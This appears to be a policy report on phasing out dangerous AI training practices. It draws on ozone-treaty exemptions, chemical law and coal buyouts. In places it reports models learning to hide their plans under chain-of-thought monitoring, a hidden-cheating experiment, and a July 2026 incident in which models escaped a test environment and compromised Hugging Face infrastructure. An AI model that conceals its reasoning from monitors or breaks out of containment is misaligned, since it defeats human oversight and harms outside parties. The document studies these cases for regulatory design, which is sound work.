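In the first row, halving the number of uses halves the risk, as with CFCs. In the second, halving them barely helps, and even a single use leaves a risk that no government would accept. A phase-out in steps therefore suits practices where each use is quite unlikely to end in disaster, or where the harm is a gradual loss, as when monitors miss a little more each year. If drafters believe that one complete loop of recursive self-improvement could put AI beyond human control, they should stop the practice before the first one instead of allowing half as many loops next year.

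Some uses of a dangerous practice are riskier than others. If a regulator halves the number of training runs above some size, companies will give up the ones they value least, which are probably the smaller and less dangerous ones. The steps of a phase-out should therefore start with the most capable models and work down.

The amount can also matter within a single training run. In OpenAI's experiment that used a monitor in the reward, a little pressure on the chain of thought led to more honest work, but with more pressure the model learned to hide its plans. A limit on the share of graded reasoning would therefore reduce the harm. But nobody knows how much pressure causes this change, or whether the amount is the same for larger models, so a step of 5 per cent, for example, would be a guess.

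Phase-outs are usually gradual because sudden change is disruptive. Refrigerators last for 15 or 20 years, and hospitals could not throw theirs out in 1987. AI developers have much less equipment that works only with the old method. The same chips can run a different training program the next day, and OpenAI's researchers found other uses for most of their freed computing power within a week. Where a substitute already exists, as it does for grading the chain of thought, a notice period mainly protects training runs already under way, which may represent months of work. One model generation is probably long enough. A practice with no substitute needs more time, or a decision to give up the benefit.

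Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. That argument is much weaker against ending one listed practice, because companies could still compete by other methods.

An immediate stop carries a particular danger if it later fails. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies under a cap would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Someone could steal these algorithms, and if governments relaxed the cap or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the cap. If gw is right about OpenAI's two lost years, the leap of 2026 was a small example. Larsen and colleagues think the time gained is usually worth this risk, and would reduce it by also limiting research into better pretraining algorithms. A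 permanent end date should help too, because companies have little reason to pay for research into a method they will never be allowed to use, but good reason to continue it if they expect the limit to lift in a year or two.

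## Granting exemptions without defeating the schedule

When a practice's end date arrives, some users will still have no alternative, and others will falsely claim to have none. The parties to the Montreal Protocol judged such claims by a strict test for CFCs and most other chemicals, and by a looser one for the pesticide methyl bromide. In the late 1990s, the United States received exemptions under the strict test for roughly 1 per cent of its CFC baseline a year. Its methyl bromide exemptions under the looser test started at 37 per cent of baseline.

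### CFC inhalers and the essential-use test

Governments wrote the strict test in 1992, at the meeting that moved the end of CFC production forward to 1996. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it meets two conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society.
- It has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

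Even then, a country may make or import more of the chemical only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing stocks can't meet their needs. In 1993 the members approved no new halon production for 1994 because most users had alternatives and the rest could use existing halon.

A company that wants an exemption has to persuade its government to nominate the use at least nine months before the members' annual meeting (six for halons). The technology panel checks how much the users need, for how long, and what would make a substitute available sooner, and then the members decide. The panel also has to review previously approved uses and identify any that no longer qualify.

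The main essential use was the metered-dose inhaler, which uses liquefied gas to push a measured puff of medicine into the lungs. Asthma patients needed it, and in the early 1990s nobody sold a version without CFCs. The medicine, valves and seals all behaved differently in the new propellants, so drug companies had to redesign each product and test it on patients. The first CFC-free inhalers went on sale in the mid-1990s, but American regulators would not withdraw the old version of a common drug until companies had at least two replacements on the market and could make enough for everyone.

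Meanwhile, the members kept narrowing the exemption. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* lists three later decisions alongside the original criteria. The first, in 2000, limited the exemption for newly approved CFC inhalers to products that individually met the criteria. Another, in 2003, required governments to name the drugs and the countries where companies would sell them, and to plan an end to CFC inhalers for salbutamol, the most common asthma drug. The United States stopped selling those inhalers at the end of 2008 and the last of its other CFC inhalers at the end of 2013. China received the final exemption, for 2015.

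The exemption therefore lasted almost two decades after the 1996 deadline, but it covered only small and shrinking amounts. Patients bore some of the cost. The new American salbutamol inhalers were under patent, and insured patients' average payment per prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the switch. Most of the replacements use HFCs, so companies are now redesigning inhalers again.

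### Methyl bromide and the critical-use test

Growers pump methyl bromide into soil to kill weeds, fungi and worms before planting strawberries or tomatoes. American law would originally have ended production in 2001, but Congress moved the date to 2005, the treaty's deadline for developed countries (Congressional Research Service, 2004). The treaty's members had agreed on that deadline in 1997, along with a more generous exemption.

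Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use of methyl bromide is critical if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible alternative suited to the crop and local circumstances. The panel reviews the alternatives and the efforts to reduce use, but not the claim of disruption. The nominating government, whose voters include farmers, judges that claim itself.

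| Year | US exemption, tonnes | Share of 1991 baseline | US stocks when the year began, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% | 12,994 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% | 6,458 |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% | 3,064 |
| 2013 | 562 | 2.2% | 627 |
| 2015 | 377 | 1.5% | 158 |

The schedule had limited developed countries to 30 per cent of baseline in 2003 and 2004, the two years before the deadline. The American exemption for the first year after production was supposed to end exceeded that limit. The members compromised by limiting new production to 30 per cent and requiring the rest to come from stocks.

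They had also agreed that nobody should make more if stocks were sufficient. By the stock figures on EPA's *Methyl Bromide* page, companies started three of the five years in the table with more than the whole exemption. Some of this was a reserve in case a factory failed, and the owners did not have to sell to the farmers who needed it. Still, the condition seems to have done little to stop new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA over this, but in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions made at the members' meetings were not law that an American court could enforce. Drafters who want conditions on exemptions to hold should therefore put them in the treaty itself or in national statutes.

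The slow procedure also favoured existing users. Each round of applications took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, so officials had to guess which alternatives a grower would have by then. The exempted amounts still fell, as growers adopted other fumigants and the members rejected part of what governments requested. Governments still seeking exemptions after 2005 also had to submit a national strategy for ending them, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The last American exemption was for 2016, twelve seasons after the deadline, and covered strawberries and dry-cured pork. Other countries kept theirs for longer, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/9* covers exemptions for 2019 and 2020.

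The members chose a much simpler arrangement for emergencies. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide, and the country only has to notify the secretariat first. The panel then assesses the use against the critical-use criteria, and the members review it at their next meeting. Because the amount is small, a wrong claim does little damage before anyone checks it.

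### Exemptions that expire

Under the Stockholm Convention, a country that wants to keep using a listed chemical for a permitted purpose adds its name to a public register. Nobody has to approve the entry, but it normally expires after five years. To keep the exemption, the country must submit a report justifying it, and the other members may grant up to five more years. Once no country is registered for a particular use, no country can register for that use again. This rule helps because each government that drops out makes it harder for the others to argue that they have no choice. A separate category, which covers DDT for malaria control, has no automatic end date, but the members review it periodically.

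The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, sets a "sunset date" for each substance on its authorisation list. After that date, each use needs permission from the European Commission. The applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The Commission sets a review date for each permission it grants.

This puts the burden of proof on the company, but a company that applies in time may carry on until the Commission decides. Chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing chemical that factories use for metal plating, reached its sunset date in September 2017. The Commission approved the largest application more than three years later. In 2023 the EU's highest court annulled that approval, partly because the Commission had not properly established that alternatives were lacking, but kept it in force for another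 year to avoid disruption. The applicants and their customers got more than six years of use after the sunset date, even though no one had validly established their case. An AI company given that much time could train several generations of models.

### Feedstocks and quarantine

The ozone treaty leaves some uses out of its limits. One is feedstock, a chemical that a factory turns into another chemical. Governments subtract feedstock from production before they calculate whether a country has met its limit. They have to report the amounts, but nobody has to apply for permission, and the treaty sets no end date for the use.

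Some feedstock leaks, and its use has grown to well over a million tonnes a year. The treaty's experts long assumed that about half a per cent escapes, which is 5,000 tonnes for every million used. Measurements of the air suggest that real losses are larger. Roughly 40,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride escape each year, although feedstock is its only large permitted use, and leaks from chemical plants seem to explain much of this. Five minor CFCs also became more common in the atmosphere between 2010 and 2020, and factories make or release at least three of them when producing HFCs. Feedstock emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by seven years.

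The members also left methyl bromide out of the phase-out when it is used for quarantine or to treat goods shortly before export. Each government decides which treatments qualify, and international plant-health rules for wooden pallets accept either heat or methyl bromide. This use has stayed near 10,000 tonnes a year, more than the largest American critical-use exemption, and now accounts for nearly all reported use of the gas. It has continued without any test, although the members spent years arguing over exemptions of similar size that eventually ended.

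### What a drafter has to decide

| Arrangement | Who applies | Who judges need | Who must prove the case | When it lapses | Is the total capped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential use | Government | All members, after expert review | Nominating government | After the approved years | Yes, by approved tonnage |
| Critical use | Government | That same government; members judge alternatives | Nominating government | After the approved years | By yearly tonnage, with no lasting ceiling |
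| Stockholm register | Government | Nobody at first; members on renewal | Government, on renewal | After five years by default | Usually not |
| REACH authorisation | Company | European Commission | Company | At a review date, with delays | Not across companies |
| Feedstock and quarantine | Nobody | Nobody, or each government for itself | Anyone who wants a limit | Never | No |

The most important of these choices is probably what happens when nobody acts. An essential-use exemption ends unless the members renew it, so its supporters have to persuade them each time. With feedstocks, people who want a limit have to persuade governments to amend the treaty.

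A cap on exemptions is harder to apply to AI, because a single exempted training run may create most of the danger if it produces the most capable model. An AI phase-out would therefore need to limit how capable an exempted model may be, as well as how many exemptions regulators grant.

### The exemptions people would request for AI

The first requests for exemptions will probably resemble those that chemical law already accommodates. REACH, for example, gives special treatment to defence, raw materials inside factories, and research that uses less than a tonne a year. MIRI's draft treaty and Amodei's waiting period would treat similar requests very differently from each other.

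| Request | MIRI's draft treaty | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Governments may vote to exempt safety evaluations; research into better training methods faces separate controls | Continues during the wait |
| Defence and intelligence | No exemption from the training limits | Military use can continue during the wait |
| Medicine | Governments may vote to exempt it | Medical use can continue during the wait |
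| Small academic projects | No permission needed below 10²² FLOP | The rule covers only companies at or near the frontier |
| Models already in training | No exemption; a run above the cap must stop | Training can finish; the wait comes afterwards |

The exemption procedure in MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is stricter than the essential-use test in one respect and looser in others. An exemption needs the votes of two-thirds of a 15-member council, and the head of the new agency must consider the activity safe. But the article on training does not require applicants to show that they lack an alternative, and it sets no expiry date. Ordinary runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are approved automatically if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can prevent this by asking for more time, as often as it likes, though governments may appeal if the delay is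 excessive. The draft also gives the agency's head an emergency power that works in the opposite direction from the 20-tonne rule. If waiting would create a security risk, the head can change the training thresholds immediately, for 30 days.

#### Safety research

Amodei's exemption depends on the purpose of the work. Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter analysis. The company promises not to use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and criticises it as far too weak. But research aimed at safety can also improve capability. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human ratings partly to make models follow people's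 wishes, and it then helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted. The quarantine exemption has the same weakness, because identical cylinders of gas can treat a quarantined cargo or a strawberry field.

Some safety research needs an exemption. OpenAI's researchers penalised a model's chain of thought in their experiment on hidden cheating, and that experiment produced the best evidence for ending the practice. A regulator could approve such experiments by name, for a fixed period, on models well below the frontier, and forbid the developer to release the resulting model or train other models on its outputs. This would allow the research while removing most of the commercial reason to misuse the exemption.

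#### Medicine and small projects

Patients needed the drug in an inhaler but had no special need for CFCs. An AI regulator should similarly ask whether a medical model needs the *listed practice*. A hospital can use a model that reasons in readable text, so a ban on deep latent reasoning would rarely justify a medical exemption. A compute cap, however, could cover some biology models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and would need no permission under MIRI's draft. ESM3, a 2024 model that can also design proteins, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would be just over the cap. Governments could reasonably exempt a model that handles only proteins, subject to checks for biological weapons risks. They should be much more careful with a general model whose owner says it will be used for medicine, since it could also be used for many other things.

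Academics mostly need a size limit below which they can work without asking permission. According to Fortune (2026), many of the regulations Anthropic has favoured exempt less capable models, or companies with revenue or training budgets below a set level. A revenue limit is easy to check and spares small firms paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded new company may have almost no revenue. A compute limit is more closely tied to the activity being phased out, though regulators would have to lower it as algorithms improve.

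Amodei's proposal also exempts small upgrades, because the wait applies only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the wait would slow AI research, it generously assumed that the wait would cover every incremental improvement, as Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the wait doesn't cover small upgrades, a company could improve its internal model in many steps, each too small to trigger a wait. A drafter could prevent this by measuring each upgrade against the last model that completed a full wait, so that small gains add up.

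#### Models already in training

A developer halfway through a training run will ask to finish it. But if any run that begins before the deadline may finish, every company has a reason to start its largest possible run just before the deadline. MIRI's draft avoids this by halting any run above the cap until the agency approves it, and by applying the lower post-training limit to further work on older models. A milder rule could exempt only runs that began before governments published the first draft of the agreement, and only for a few months, so that companies could not qualify by rushing to start a run.

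### Defence and the Council of Europe convention

Governments will want exemptions for themselves, and the first binding international treaty on AI contains extensive exemptions. Members of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, negotiated the convention with outside governments including the United States, Canada and Japan, and it opened for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concludes that the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity will probably limit the convention's effectiveness.

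The convention's article on scope sets out the exemptions. The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can apply the same duties or choose its own way of addressing the risks. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The convention may therefore place no new duty on an army, or on a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff.

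According to Hoxtell, American officials pressed for a treaty that covered only public-sector uses of AI, partly because Congress had not settled its own approach. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American push for flexibility, especially for companies. The European Commission and many EU countries accepted a less demanding text to attract more signatories, knowing that the EU's own AI law would still bind companies in Europe. Campaign groups warned that the result could become a declaration of principles with little binding force.

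The ozone treaty, which brought countries together first and added duties later, is a weak precedent for this compromise. Its first members included the largest CFC producers, and its limits covered their main products. Frontier AI development happens mostly inside private companies, and governments may well run the most secretive projects. A treaty that leaves out both companies and government projects has little to tighten later.

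MIRI's draft bars governments from conducting training runs above its limits and requires them to stop companies from doing so. It accommodates secrecy in how inspectors check chips at sensitive sites, but the limits stay the same. This fits the danger better than exempting governments would, since a model that escapes control does the same damage whether a company or an intelligence agency trained it, but governments will find it much harder to accept.

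The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, such as testing gas masks and antidotes. Larger-scale work must take place at one small facility that the government declares and inspectors visit. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it. An AI agreement could similarly allow each government one declared site with a small, fixed amount of computing power for testing defences. The comparison is weaker for armies that want an advantage from AI. A few grams of nerve agent are enough to test a mask, but a military planner may want the most capable model available, and an exemption for that purpose would undo the phase-out.

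### Work that stays inside a company

Many AI rules apply when a developer releases a model, so they don't cover a model that a company never sells or publishes. The ozone treaty treats feedstocks in much the same way, on the assumption that a chemical that stays inside the plant can't harm anyone outside. Like a feedstock, an internal model also helps to make the next product. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic says it has passed its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A phase-out that ignored internal use would therefore miss most of the practice that could lead to recursive self-improvement.

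Models used only internally can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test with no customers involved, models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and European regulators, but that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

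Exempting an internal model is in one way worse than exempting a feedstock. A factory destroys most of the feedstock in the reaction, but a company still has its model after using it and can run thousands of copies. The company can also use the model to pass the benefit of a listed practice to a released product. For example, it could grade an internal model's chain of thought, then train a public model on the internal model's answers. The public model would never have undergone the listed practice, but its abilities and possible faults would come from a model that had.

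Amodei's proposed law addresses part of this by requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training or internally deploying a new frontier model. A phase-out could likewise count every covered training run from its first day, whatever the developer planned to do with the model, and require developers to apply for exemptions. The ozone treaty's members at least required reports on feedstocks, so when scientists found unexpected gases in the air, they could compare their measurements with the reported figures. Developers should have to report exempted AI work too, including work that regulators consider harmless, because it may not stay inside the company as assumed.

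## Paying for the change

Users often ask for an exemption because they can't afford to switch. An alternative to exempting them is for someone else to pay for the switch. The members of the ozone treaty have done this for developing countries since 1991, and those countries also get later deadlines.

### How the Multilateral Fund works

Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund roughly in proportion to their UN dues, and no country's share may exceed 22 per cent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* based contributions for 2024 to 2026 on $175.2 million a year, so the largest contributor owed at most about $38.5 million a year. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects, and the World Bank and three UN agencies carry out most of them.

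The Fund pays a project's incremental cost, which is the extra cost of switching to the substitute minus any savings it brings. Eligible costs include new equipment, patents and designs, staff training, and scrapping machinery before it wears out, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

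Take an invented refrigerator factory that uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, safety systems and training | $1,300,000 |
| Extra capacity the owner wanted anyway | −$200,000 |
| Dearer refrigerant and parts, for one year | +$150,000 |
| Savings on a cheaper gas for the insulating foam, for one year | −$50,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$1,200,000** |
| Share of the factory owned by a company from a developed country (25%) | −$300,000 |
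| **Grant** | **$900,000** |

The grant comes to $9 per kilogram of yearly CFC use it ends. For household refrigerators, the Fund normally paid up to $13.76 a kilogram, so the committee could approve this project. If the factory used only 50 tonnes, the same work would cost $18 a kilogram. The Fund would then pay at most $688,000, and the owner would have to pay the rest.

The deduction for foreign owners stops a multinational from collecting aid meant for poorer countries. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel cut its estimates for manufacturing by 15 per cent to allow for it. Running costs count only for a limited time, because after that the factory's competitors should be paying them too.

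Paying one factory to stop using CFCs achieves little if a rival then buys the CFCs that the factory gave up. For larger programmes, the Fund therefore makes an agreement with the government, which promises to keep the whole country's use under a limit that falls over several years. The Fund pays in instalments, usually after an independent check that the country met its earlier limits, and it can deduct a set sum for every kilogram over the limit. It also records how much of each chemical a country may still claim money to phase out and subtracts every cut it finances, so a government can't claim twice for the same cut. In plans to end HCFCs, the committee holds back 10 per cent of the funding for the refrigerator and air-conditioner servicing sector until the final year.

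### What the Fund has spent

By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the committee had approved $4.49 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The money has gone to 144 countries and ended 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The approved funding comes to about $9 a kilogram, but this is only a rough guide to cost because the tonnage adds production to consumption and some of the money went to HFCs.

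Spending on HFCs is still small. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the Multilateral Fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for a total of $174.5 million, or less than $2 million per country on average. The Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling* gives a ten-year total of $295.6 million for all work related to the Kigali Amendment, including energy efficiency and the handling of old refrigerant.

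The next few years should cost far more, because most developing countries have to make their first real cut in HFCs in 2029 while also finishing their phase-out of HCFCs. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. The panel's latest estimate of what was needed was $1.230 to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers between 41 and 57 per cent of it. Only $360 million of the budget is new money, down from $525.6 million in the previous three years, and the other $335 million is carried over.

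The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate. The carry-over partly supports this, since the Fund evidently hadn't spent its money as fast as donors supplied it. The panel's estimate may also be too high, because it assumed that every remaining country would ratify the amendment by 2029. But countries accepted their HFC limits expecting help with the cost, and a shortfall would give them an excuse to miss those limits. An AI agreement that promised money every three years would face the same risk, with much less time to recover from a missed deadline.

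### Closing CFC factories in China and India

Converting refrigerator makers reduces demand for CFCs, but the chemical plants can still make them. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay for shutting down that production too.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agreed in 1999 | $150 million | $82 million |
| Yearly output to end | About 50,000 tonnes | About 22,600 tonnes |
| Original end date | 2010 | 2010 |
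| Extra payment for stopping early | $10 million | About $3 million |
| Production for general use ended | July 2007 | August 2008 |

Both governments had to keep national output under a limit that fell every year, and auditors visited the plants before the Fund released each instalment. Owners who closed a production line had to dismantle it and destroy the main equipment so that nobody could restart it or sell it to another producer. The Fund paid between $3 and $4 for each kilogram of annual output. The payments for stopping early look like especially good value because they ended production more than a year before the deadline for a small fraction of the original price.

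India's CFC producers could make HCFC-22 in the same plants. When governments decided to end HCFCs as well, the Fund's members argued for years over whether a plant that had taken money to stop making CFCs could claim again for HCFC-22. In 2013 the Fund approved an HCFC agreement with China worth up to $385 million. To prevent one version of this problem, the agreement bars plants that take the money from switching to making HCFCs for feedstock, a use the treaty doesn't limit.

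If governments paid an AI company to give up one kind of latent reasoning, the company might adopt a close variant and ask for money again. A payment agreement should therefore cover the whole class of practices and bar the company from claiming for a substitute that does the same harm. Governments would also struggle to find an equivalent of destroying equipment, because a company's staff can rewrite training code after deleting it.

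### Germany's coal tenders

Under one of the two payment methods in Germany's 2020 coal law, owners of hard-coal power stations bid in a series of tenders, each asking for a price per megawatt to stop burning coal. The regulator ranked the bids by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide, lowest first. Suppose station A asked for €60,000 a megawatt and emitted 4,000 tonnes a year for each megawatt, while station B asked for €40,000 and emitted 2,000. A would rank ahead of B, at €15 a tonne against €20, even though it asked for more per megawatt.

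The law capped bids at €165,000 a megawatt in the first round, and the cap fell to €89,000 by the last. After that, the government could order stations to close without compensating their owners. Owners who waited were therefore likely to be paid less.

In the first round, in September 2020, eleven bids won a total of €317 million for closing 4,788 megawatts. The average was about €66,000 a megawatt, well below the cap, so competition seems to have saved the government money. Lignite, a soft brown coal, had only two big producers, too few for a useful auction, so the government negotiated with them. It agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and up to €1.75 billion to LEAG.

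Critics argued that some of these plants would have closed anyway, because European carbon permits were becoming more expensive and wind and solar power were getting cheaper. The winners of the first tender included Moorburg, a Hamburg power station only about five years old whose owner had already written off much of its value. The European Commission questioned whether Germany should compensate lignite companies for profits they expected to lose far into the future. In 2022 RWE agreed to leave coal in 2030 instead of 2038 without extra money, which suggests it no longer expected to earn much from coal in those eight years.

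Nobody could be sure of this in 2020, though. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, coal stations became very profitable for a while, and Germany brought some back into service. Any buyout requires the government to guess what the owner would have done without it, and the owner usually knows more.

If governments decide to pay AI developers to end a dangerous practice, payments that fall over time, with a compulsory end date, would be worth copying. Competitive bidding probably wouldn't work, because the few frontier developers could easily guess one another's bids. Governments would then have to negotiate, much as Germany did with lignite, and would need access to the companies' accounts first.

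### Credits for destroying HFC-23

A factory that makes HCFC-22 also produces a little HFC-23, a waste gas with an extremely strong warming effect. The factory can burn it cheaply. In the 2000s the UN's Clean Development Mechanism paid factories in developing countries to do so by giving them carbon credits, which they could sell to companies and governments in rich countries that had emission targets.

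The credits were worth far more than the work cost. Under the rules of the time, each kilogram of HFC-23 counted as 11.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning it cost roughly €0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a credit for that tonne might sell for €10. A factory's income therefore depended on how much waste it made with each tonne of HCFC-22:

| Waste rate | HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 | Credits | Income at €10 a credit | Cost of burning |
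|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 14 kg | 164 | €1,640 | €33 |
| 3% | 30 kg | 351 | €3,510 | €70 |

HCFC-22 sold for less than €2,000 a tonne, so a factory with a high waste rate could earn more from credits for its waste than from its product. Engineers can lower the rate by running the process carefully, but the credits gave them a reason not to. The credits also subsidised HCFC-22, which governments were trying to phase out. Michael Wara, a researcher at Stanford, estimated in 2007 that buyers would spend €4.7 billion on these credits for work that cost less than €100 million.

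The scheme's designers had foreseen part of the danger, so they admitted only existing factories and gave no credits for waste above 3 per cent or for output above past levels. Even so, plant records later showed that some factories made less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits and more once they could claim again. In Russia, where a related scheme ended up without effective limits, factories raised their waste to levels they had never reported before. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

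The Multilateral Fund now pays for the equipment and running costs of destroying HFC-23 or producing less of it. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that this work and planning for cuts in HFC production would need only about $12 million for 2027 to 2029. Air measurements still point to higher HFC-23 emissions than countries report, so the funding hasn't solved the whole problem.

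Payment must not rise with the harm. If a government pays a company more for each unit of harm avoided than it costs the company to create and then remove that unit, the company profits by creating more. An AI scheme that paid for each cancelled training run would give companies a reason to announce runs they never meant to start. A reward for each dangerous skill removed from a model would make it profitable to train such skills first. A safer scheme would pay a fixed sum for the verified cost of switching, based on what a company was doing before anyone proposed the payment.

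### Who could claim for an AI practice

Developers would have the most direct claim to compensation. Ending a practice could leave them with unfinished training runs, code they can't use, and models they have to retrain. A ban on grading the chain of thought might cost them little, since they can already grade final answers instead. A low compute cap would cost them an enormous amount, because they have built their businesses on larger runs.

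Data centre owners would say they had bought chips and signed leases for work that was now illegal. Customers who rent models through the cloud would have to switch models and retest their products, which could be expensive for a hospital with approved medical software. Governments of poorer countries might object if rich countries had promised them advanced AI and then restricted it. Their claim would be the hardest to price because they would lose a benefit they had not yet received.

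Big Tech's total spending commitments overstate the sums involved in ending one AI training practice, because most of what the companies will buy could serve other purposes. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total is nearly 600 times everything donors have pledged to the Multilateral Fund since 1991, but it includes buildings, energy, leases of up to 30 years, and some items unrelated to AI.

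A rough way to separate the two is

loss = V × s × (1 − u),

where V is the value of the investment, s is the share of it that the practice uses, and u is the fraction of that share's value that survives in its next-best use. Suppose a listed practice takes up 5 per cent of the whole $3 trillion, and the equipment keeps 80 per cent of its value when its owners switch it to something else. The loss is $3 trillion × 0.05 × 0.2 = $30 billion. If a strict compute cap affected 60 per cent of the investment and halved the value of that part, the loss would be $900 billion.

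These shares are invented, but they show why the choice of practice matters much more than the headline total. The value of u is probably high for narrow practices, as OpenAI's quick reuse of the computing power freed from Astra suggests. It would be lower under a cap that covered nearly all large training runs, because every owner would be looking for other customers at once.

The Fund's grants to manufacturers cover the cost of conversion but not expected profits. An AI scheme would need the same limit to have any chance of staying affordable, because a developer that had hoped to dominate the market with deep latent reasoning could claim almost any amount in lost profits.

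#### Notice instead of payment

Governments don't always have to pay when they end a business. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts seldom apply this requirement to rules that only restrict how owners use their property. Courts consider the size of the loss, the character of the rule, and whether investors could reasonably have expected the business to continue.

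The Dutch coal phase-out shows that notice can affect whether companies are compensated. A law of December 2019 banned coal in power stations and gave the newest ones until 2030. RWE and Uniper sued for compensation, but in 2022 a court in The Hague rejected their claims, partly because the companies could have foreseen such a law and had time to adapt. An older power station in Amsterdam had to stop burning coal at the end of 2019, and its owner received €52.5 million.

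Ten years' notice is far too long for a dangerous AI practice. Even two or three years would let owners recover a good part of their spending on AI chips, which lose much of their value within about five years as better ones arrive. Leases and power contracts last longer, but their holders can usually find another use for a building with a large electricity supply. Governments can also give notice early by publishing a list of practices they may phase out, which makes it harder for later investors to say that a rule surprised them.

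### Payment without cash

The Fund's grants mostly buy equipment and training that help a factory make something else. An AI agreement could also provide resources directly, and the most developed proposals are for computing power. Participants at a November 2026 AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, suggested giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together on the plan, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

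A month earlier, Nigeria had proposed that African countries pool their computing resources so that researchers could run work too large for any one country (Whitehead, 2026, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*). According to the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres has also called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries.

A treaty could offer these pools as compensation for giving up a dangerous practice, although nobody offered them for that purpose. Member countries would receive a yearly allowance of computing time, which the operator would renew after checking that they had kept to the agreement. The operator could also see roughly what users run, and refuse to run the listed practice on its machines. If a country broke the agreement, the operator could stop supplying time, whereas a cash grant would be hard to recover once spent.

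That same control could make the offer unattractive. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", and a pool that foreign donors can switch off falls short of that. Regional ownership would help, and so would a rule that the operator can cut off a country only after an independent finding that the country broke the agreement. The pool also has to be small enough, or closely enough supervised, that it doesn't give more people the means to do what the treaty forbids.

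Access to finished models would be cheaper to provide. A developer could offer free or discounted use to hospitals, schools and governments in member countries. For many of these countries, this would be worth more than chips, which need engineers and reliable power. But it would do little for countries that want their own AI industry, and would deepen their dependence on a few foreign companies.

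Governments could pay developers through research contracts. A contract might fund work on making written reasoning more faithful, on condition that the developer publishes the results and lets competitors use them. Without that condition, the largest companies could collect public money for work they would have done anyway, since safety research often improves products too. Critics made a similar complaint about the German coal owners.

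Purchase commitments pay companies directly for supplying the substitute. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, if companies supplied them to poor countries at a low long-term price. Companies received the money only for vaccine they delivered. Governments could similarly promise to buy AI services only from models that reason in readable text, and to pay a little more for them. If such models need 20 per cent more computing, a 20 per cent premium would cover the extra cost on government contracts. The promise would influence developers only if governments bought enough, and the premium should end once every competitor has to follow the same rule.

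### The case against paying

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972. It holds that whoever causes pollution should pay to prevent it. The ozone treaty largely follows this principle for developed countries. DuPont received nothing from the Multilateral Fund for closing its CFC plants, and in 1990 the United States began taxing CFCs at $1.37 a pound. The tax rose over time, which encouraged users to switch and raised money for the government.

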